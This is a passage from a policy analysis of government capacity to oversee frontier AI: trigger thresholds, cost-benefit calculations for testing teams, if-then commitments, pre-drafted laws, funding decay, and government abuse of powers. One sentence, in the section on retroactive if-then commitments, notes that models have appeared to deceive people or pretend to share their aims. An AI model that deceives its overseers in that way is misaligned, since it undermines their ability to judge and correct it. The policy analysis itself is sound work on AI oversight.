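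A trigger can also go off when it should not. Suppose developers receive 500 reports of bypasses in a year, and one is serious. A trigger that catches a serious bypass nine times in ten, and wrongly reacts to 2 percent of the rest, will produce about ten false alarms that year and at most one real one. That many false alarms would be acceptable if each led to an unnecessary phone call, but not if each withdrew a product from hundreds of millions of people.

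Governments can therefore attach different consequences to different thresholds. They could require a company to call an official and preserve its logs after a weak signal, but require stronger evidence for a shutdown. Bailey proposes a set response for each level of severity, based on a scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same. But companies are designing the scale by which governments would judge them, so a body like CAISI would have to check the scores.

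A ladder does not cover a crisis that nobody foresaw. In such a crisis, the decision-maker needs some freedom to act on reasonable grounds, but this is also the part of the power that a government could most easily abuse. An order that expires after perhaps two weeks, unless a court or legislature extends it, would limit the damage from a mistake in either direction. In June the controls had no end date, and neither Anthropic nor its customers knew what would persuade officials to lift them.

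## Whether to build before the need is proven

A government that needs a capacity and cannot build it in time will wish it had started earlier. That does not prove it should start now, because the same could be said of defences against many dangers that never arrive. The case for building early needs four more premises:

1. The need is likely enough to justify the cost.
2. The capacity will suit the crisis that comes.
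3. It will still work by then.
4. It will not do more harm than good.

Critics have serious objections to all four.

### What the money would have to achieve

A simple inequality combines the premises. Building early is worthwhile if

p × f × V > B + U + M

Here p is the yearly chance of a crisis that leaves too little time after the warning to build the capacity, f is the chance that the capacity then fits the crisis and works, and V is the loss it would avert. On the other side, B is the building cost spread over the years, U is the yearly upkeep, and M is the average yearly harm from officials misusing the capacity. Slow crises do not count towards p, because a government that had waited would still be ready for them. If the yearly chance of an AI crisis is 2 percent and half of such crises arrive too fast, p is 1 percent.

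By the Institute for Progress figures given earlier, a fully equipped CAISI would cost $69 million a year more than the present one. If p is 1 percent, the fit is perfect and nobody misuses the extra capacity, it must prevent $69 million ÷ 0.01, or $6.9 billion, in damage in a crisis to justify its cost. That is about a tenth of what the Deepwater Horizon spill cost BP. An AI disaster could easily cost more, but V includes only the damage that the extra testers would prevent beyond what the existing staff, UK AISI and the companies would have prevented without them.

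The break-even loss rises quickly when the fit is poor:

| Yearly chance of need | Perfect fit | Fits half the time | Fits one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $0.69 billion | $1.4 billion | $6.9 billion |
| 1 percent | $6.9 billion | $13.8 billion | $69 billion |
| 0.1 percent | $69 billion | $138 billion | $690 billion |

Fit depends partly on other capacities. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance the developer hands over the model, a 50 percent chance CAISI has a valid test for the danger, and a 50 percent chance officials act on the result. If these chances are independent, f is 0.2, and the extra testers must avert $34.5 billion. Some of the cheapest ways to make a testing team more effective may therefore be changes outside the team, such as signing an access agreement or having a minister practise reading its reports.

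The cost is also uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger centre with its own high-security computers, which would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Spreading the set-up cost over ten years and subtracting CAISI's current budget gives a break-even loss of about $7 billion to $17 billion, assuming a 1 percent chance and perfect fit.

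But a testing team is also useful in years without a crisis. It finds weaknesses in safeguards and can tell government departments which models are safe to use. If this work were worth $40 million a year, the team's value in a crisis would have to justify only the remaining $29 million, and the break-even loss would fall to $2.9 billion.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this kind of calculation in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes or a precise model of how they happen. Experts' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody knows whether some policies would reduce the danger or increase it, and that the harm from restricting freedom is hard to measure.

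One reply is to calculate how likely a crisis must be for the capacity to be worth building. If the extra testers would avert $100 billion in damage and would suit the crisis half the time, they are worth having whenever the yearly chance of a crisis is above about one in 725. Estimates of 1 percent and 10 percent are both above that threshold, so someone unsure which is right can still decide to build. The calculation doesn't settle the question for someone unsure between 1 percent and 0.01 percent, because the threshold lies between them, and it is no help at all if the capacity might make matters worse.

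### Preparing for anything

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued against assuming that a capacity built in advance will suit the crisis that comes. He distinguished anticipation, in which a central authority tries to predict and prevent dangers, from resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected dangers and learn from them. People can imagine far more dangers than will occur and cannot tell in advance which are real. Money they spend on the wrong ones is then unavailable when a real one arrives. Wealth, spare resources and experience of small failures help with almost any danger, so Wildavsky thought a society should usually invest in those.

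*Carrying the Fire* quotes one of Wildavsky's examples, in which an earthquake in Los Angeles in 1971 killed few people, while a slightly weaker one in Managua the next year killed thousands. Wildavsky attributed the difference to wealth. But California had also had earthquake rules for new buildings since the 1930s, a clear case of anticipation.

According to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), Wildavsky preferred anticipation when people can predict a change and also know what to do about it. Keeping logs meets both conditions, since investigators will almost certainly need them and every large company knows how to store them. Protecting model weights meets the first condition, but engineers know much more about stopping criminals than about stopping the most capable states. A detailed plan for fighting a rogue AI probably meets neither condition.

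Short thought that Wildavsky's general preference for resilience rested on questionable and possibly dangerous assumptions. Scientists discovered many hazards through careful monitoring, which might not have happened if governments had anticipated as little as Wildavsky wanted. Wildavsky also added up benefits and harms without saying much about who receives each. An AI developer profits if an experiment goes well, but a hospital that never agreed to take part may be harmed if it goes badly.

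Trial and error also works only if people can survive and correct the errors. Many AI incidents meet this condition, including those that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July, but publishing a dangerous model's weights does not.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar case for resilience in AI. They expect AI to spread gradually through the economy and remain under human control, as earlier technologies did. They want governments to reject what they call nonproliferation, which means using export controls, licences or bans on open-weight models to limit who can obtain powerful AI. In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that such limits delay access by a few months at most. If a cheaper way to train models then makes the limits ineffective, a society that relied on them will have few other defences. They point out that software for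 finding security flaws automatically has been free and superhuman for years, and that defenders came to rely on it. They concede that the early internet was rough, and that 15-year-olds brought down major websites.

However, Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience as action taken before harm occurs. Their list of policies that would help whatever AI turns out to be includes early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. These policies cover most of what this reference calls incident channels and much of what a testing team needs. Narayanan and Kapoor are much more likely to object to a compute register used for licensing, or to a power to block releases. So the disagreement about building early is narrower than the choice between anticipation and resilience suggests.

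Resilience also takes time to build. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and want schools, hospitals and power grids to get help finding their security flaws. This requires new laws, budgets and cooperation among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the US government is good at any of it. General defences may be slower to build than a single testing team, because thousands of organisations have to change. If restrictions provide only a few extra months, most of that work has to start before the restrictions do.

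Wildavsky's argument still gives a reason to prefer capacities that suit many crises. Suppose a set of specialised biological tests would prevent $50 billion in damage in the right crisis, but has only a 10 percent chance of suiting the crisis that occurs. A team of generalists would prevent $15 billion and has a 50 percent chance of being suitable. If the chance of needing such a capacity is 1 percent a year, the tests would prevent an expected $50 million in damage a year and the generalists $75 million, so only the generalists would justify spending $69 million a year.

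The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, fears that controls on AI will take money and attention away from general defences. Its paper *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027, about ten times what it would take to fully equip CAISI. But the paper does not show that controls on AI caused the proposed cut, and a government could choose to pay for both.

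### Waiting until a model crosses a line

A middle course is to commit now to measures that take effect only when AI reaches a specified capability. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes how a company or regulator could choose a "tripwire capability", such as expertise in weapons of mass destruction, and require stronger safeguards for any model that has it. Developers whose models lack it would avoid the cost of those safeguards.

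*Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) explains why these commitments appeal to people who disagree about AI. Painter leads policy work at METR, which helped to devise them in 2023. People who think the dangers are remote have little reason to object, because if they are right, the commitments won't be triggered. Painter has also seen the commitments bring work forward, because managers hire more security and safety staff once they realise that missing safeguards could delay a future model.

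Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023. Two and a half years later, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the policy had pushed the company to develop better filters against biological misuse, which it switched on in May 2025. But the policy's thresholds were much more ambiguous than the company had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

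A trigger comes too late if the danger arrives before people can confirm the result and build the response. Suppose testing takes three months and building takes 12, so the trigger must come 15 months before the danger. If the relevant ability doubles every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimated in February for hacking, it will double 3.2 times in those 15 months, so the trigger must be set at about a ninth of the dangerous level. If it doubles every three months, the trigger must be set at one thirty-second. Ordinary models may already have passed a level that low, in which case a promise to build once they reach it would require building now.

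If the slow parts already exist and activation takes six months, the trigger has to come only nine months ahead. At the February rate, it can then be set at about a quarter of the dangerous level. Such commitments therefore work better for activating a reserve than for starting one.

Companies can also change their commitments. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed the company to pausing development if the required safeguards were not ready. In the 2026 version, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and described many of its plans as public goals instead of hard commitments. It said a single company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards, including SL5. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led the revision, points out that Anthropic had always been free to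 revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar promises.

The blog post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines promises people might have made in 2020 to pause AI development if an AI appeared to deceive people or only pretended to share their aims. Models have since done these things or come close, and development has continued. The promises are hypothetical, so nobody broke one, but people do seem to get used to a warning sign as it approaches. A law would be harder to abandon than a company policy, though it would also be harder to correct if the threshold turned out to measure the wrong thing.

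### Drafts that wait for a crisis

Another objection is that the question is moot, because governments will not pay for expensive precautions or accept limits on AI until something terrible happens. Wilkinson and colleagues largely agree about international rules. They think the United States and China are too intent on gaining an advantage to accept enforceable limits now, but that a crisis could briefly make agreement possible. Governments should therefore draft treaties in advance and keep them ready.

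Their example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used mainly for cooling. An American-led draft had existed for years before it had enough political support. For AI, they recommend that countries settle a treaty's main obligations and definitions early, write it in separate parts that negotiators can match to the crisis, and rely on existing bodies to enforce it. Countries could leave the hardest questions, such as who pays, until they are ready to adopt the treaty.

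The Kigali example supports drafting in advance. But countries reached that agreement through years of ordinary diplomacy, without a sudden disaster, so it is also evidence against the view that only a crisis creates the will to act.

American laws provide closer parallels. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm describes how a US commission published more than 80 recommendations on cybersecurity nine months before the public learned of the SolarWinds hack, a major breach of government networks. Congress drew heavily on the recommendations for a 2022 law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, surveillance proposals that officials had failed to get through Congress became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks. In a crisis, legislators turn to proposals that are already written, which may include bad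 ones that had been rejected for good reasons.

Drafting is also cheap. Ten lawyers and engineers at $350,000 each would cost $3.5 million a year. If there were a 1 percent chance that their drafts would be needed and fit the crisis perfectly, the drafts would have to avert only $350 million in losses to break even. But drafting a treaty in advance does not train inspectors. The 2022 reporting law gave CISA up to three and a half years to write the detailed rules.

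### Why unused capacity loses its funding

If a crisis has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, there is about a 90 percent chance that ten years will pass without one. During those years, a budget committee keeps paying for oversight capacity without seeing any benefit. Each quiet year makes the spending look more wasteful, although it may be weak evidence about the risk in the next. If the capacity does prevent a disaster, the committee may not see that it did.

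In 2006, fearing bird flu, California began buying mobile hospitals, ventilators and masks. In 2011, when the state was short of money, it stopped paying to store and maintain them, which saved at most about $6 million a year. In March 2020, it was searching for ventilators and masks. AI and cybersecurity bodies have been no safer. gabsherm notes that the US government dissolved the Cyber Safety Review Board, which studied major hacks, in the middle of an investigation.

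Capacity can also decay while its funding continues. Wildavsky wrote that safety "has a half-life", and in AI that half-life may be short. METR spent months devising research tasks that would take an expert a full day. According to Painter, the language models it then tested did about as well as people do in their first two hours, and he expected such tasks to become too easy for them soon. Suppose CAISI kept its staff but never renewed its tests, and the chance that the tests fitted a crisis halved every two years. After four years that chance would be a quarter of its original value, and the $6.9 billion in the first example would become $27.6 billion.

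Regular work is probably the most reliable protection. A team that tests every major release practises its skills, notices when its tests are out of date and has something to show a budget committee. Outside money could help too. A bill called the EPIC Act would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support CAISI's parent institute. The Institute for Progress recommends using this money for fellowships and partnerships, with Congress still paying for the core work. That division makes sense, because testers whose salaries depended on AI companies would find it harder to criticise those companies.

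### The danger from the government itself

Standing powers could do more damage than the crises they are meant for. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, argues in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* (2026) that governments have a conflict of interest in cybersecurity. Software companies want to find and fix flaws, but governments sometimes keep flaws secret so that their spies can use them. A model like Mythos might help Microsoft find a flaw that American intelligence has been exploiting for years. A regulator that could block such a model would therefore have a reason unrelated to safety to keep it from the public. Ball asks Democrats to imagine Donald Trump with that power, and Republicans to imagine Kamala Harris with it.

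Privileged access makes the problem worse, because government testers may receive models before anyone else and with the safeguards removed. Officials who control both testing and release could keep the best hacking tool for themselves, withhold it from political opponents, and cite classified evidence that nobody can check. At the extreme, a government with sole control of the strongest AI could use it to monitor critics and stay in power indefinitely, which might be as irreversible as the theft of model weights.

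Even a very small chance of such misuse can overturn the cost comparison. If p is 1 percent, f is one half and V is $50 billion, the capacity is worth $250 million a year, or $181 million after subtracting its $69 million cost. A yearly chance of one in 10,000 that misuse does $2 trillion in harm would outweigh that, because the expected loss is $200 million a year. These numbers are invented, but a case for building that counts unlikely AI catastrophes must also count unlikely abuses of the capacity against it.

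Oversight powers can also expand. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that a government determined to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Because AI keeps improving, the government would soon have to add more restrictions. They recall that in the 1990s the US government controlled the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

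This objection is much stronger against some capacities than others. Kapoor and Narayanan consider a measure extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has been shown, falls on people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal government procedure. A testing team that cannot ban anything does none of these, while a power to shut down models could do all three, as the June 2026 export-control letter arguably did.

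Officials can still find a power to use if none is created in advance, as that letter also showed. They will probably stretch an old law, which may have no suitable limits. But a purpose-built power is easier to use, so officials may use it more often. With a clear statute behind them, they might also have felt less pressure to withdraw the June order so soon. Whether a prepared power is safer than an improvised one therefore depends largely on the limits that come with it.

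### How well the safeguards work

Expiry dates work best when someone other than the person using the power must renew it, though even then the power may last for many years. Under a 1976 US law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president continues it. Presidents have routinely continued them, and the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force 45 years later. The PATRIOT Act's power to collect business records, by contrast, expired unless Congress voted to renew it. Congress did so several times, even after the public learned that the government had used the power to collect millions of Americans' phone records, but let it lapse in 2020.

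Courts are more independent, but they can be slow and often defer to the government on national security. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued in 1995 and won in an appeals court in 1999. An AI company could not wait four years to release a model, so judges would need a fast procedure and access to classified evidence. They would also need something definite to review. In *Leviathan Waking*, Ball points to the US drug regulator, which can reject a drug only for reasons set out in law and must explain its decision in writing and allow appeals. A similar duty would cause little delay in an emergency if officials could act first and submit their reasons a few days later.

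Separating testing from enforcement protects the evidence, because companies have less reason to hide a problem from testers who cannot punish them. Pilots likewise had less reason to hide problems once NASA took over their reports. CAISI's parent institute is not a regulator, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a body that works with developers through voluntary agreements. Ball would go further and have private organisations, licensed and overseen by the government, check developers' safety claims. This would make it harder for a president to control the results, but the organisations might compete for developers' business by being lenient. Ball is affiliated with a group that promotes such organisations.

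Separation does not make anyone follow the evidence, as CAISI's small influence on the June order showed. A law could require officials to publish the testers' findings, with secrets removed, soon after any such order. A determined president could still ignore the findings, but judges, legislators and the public would see that.
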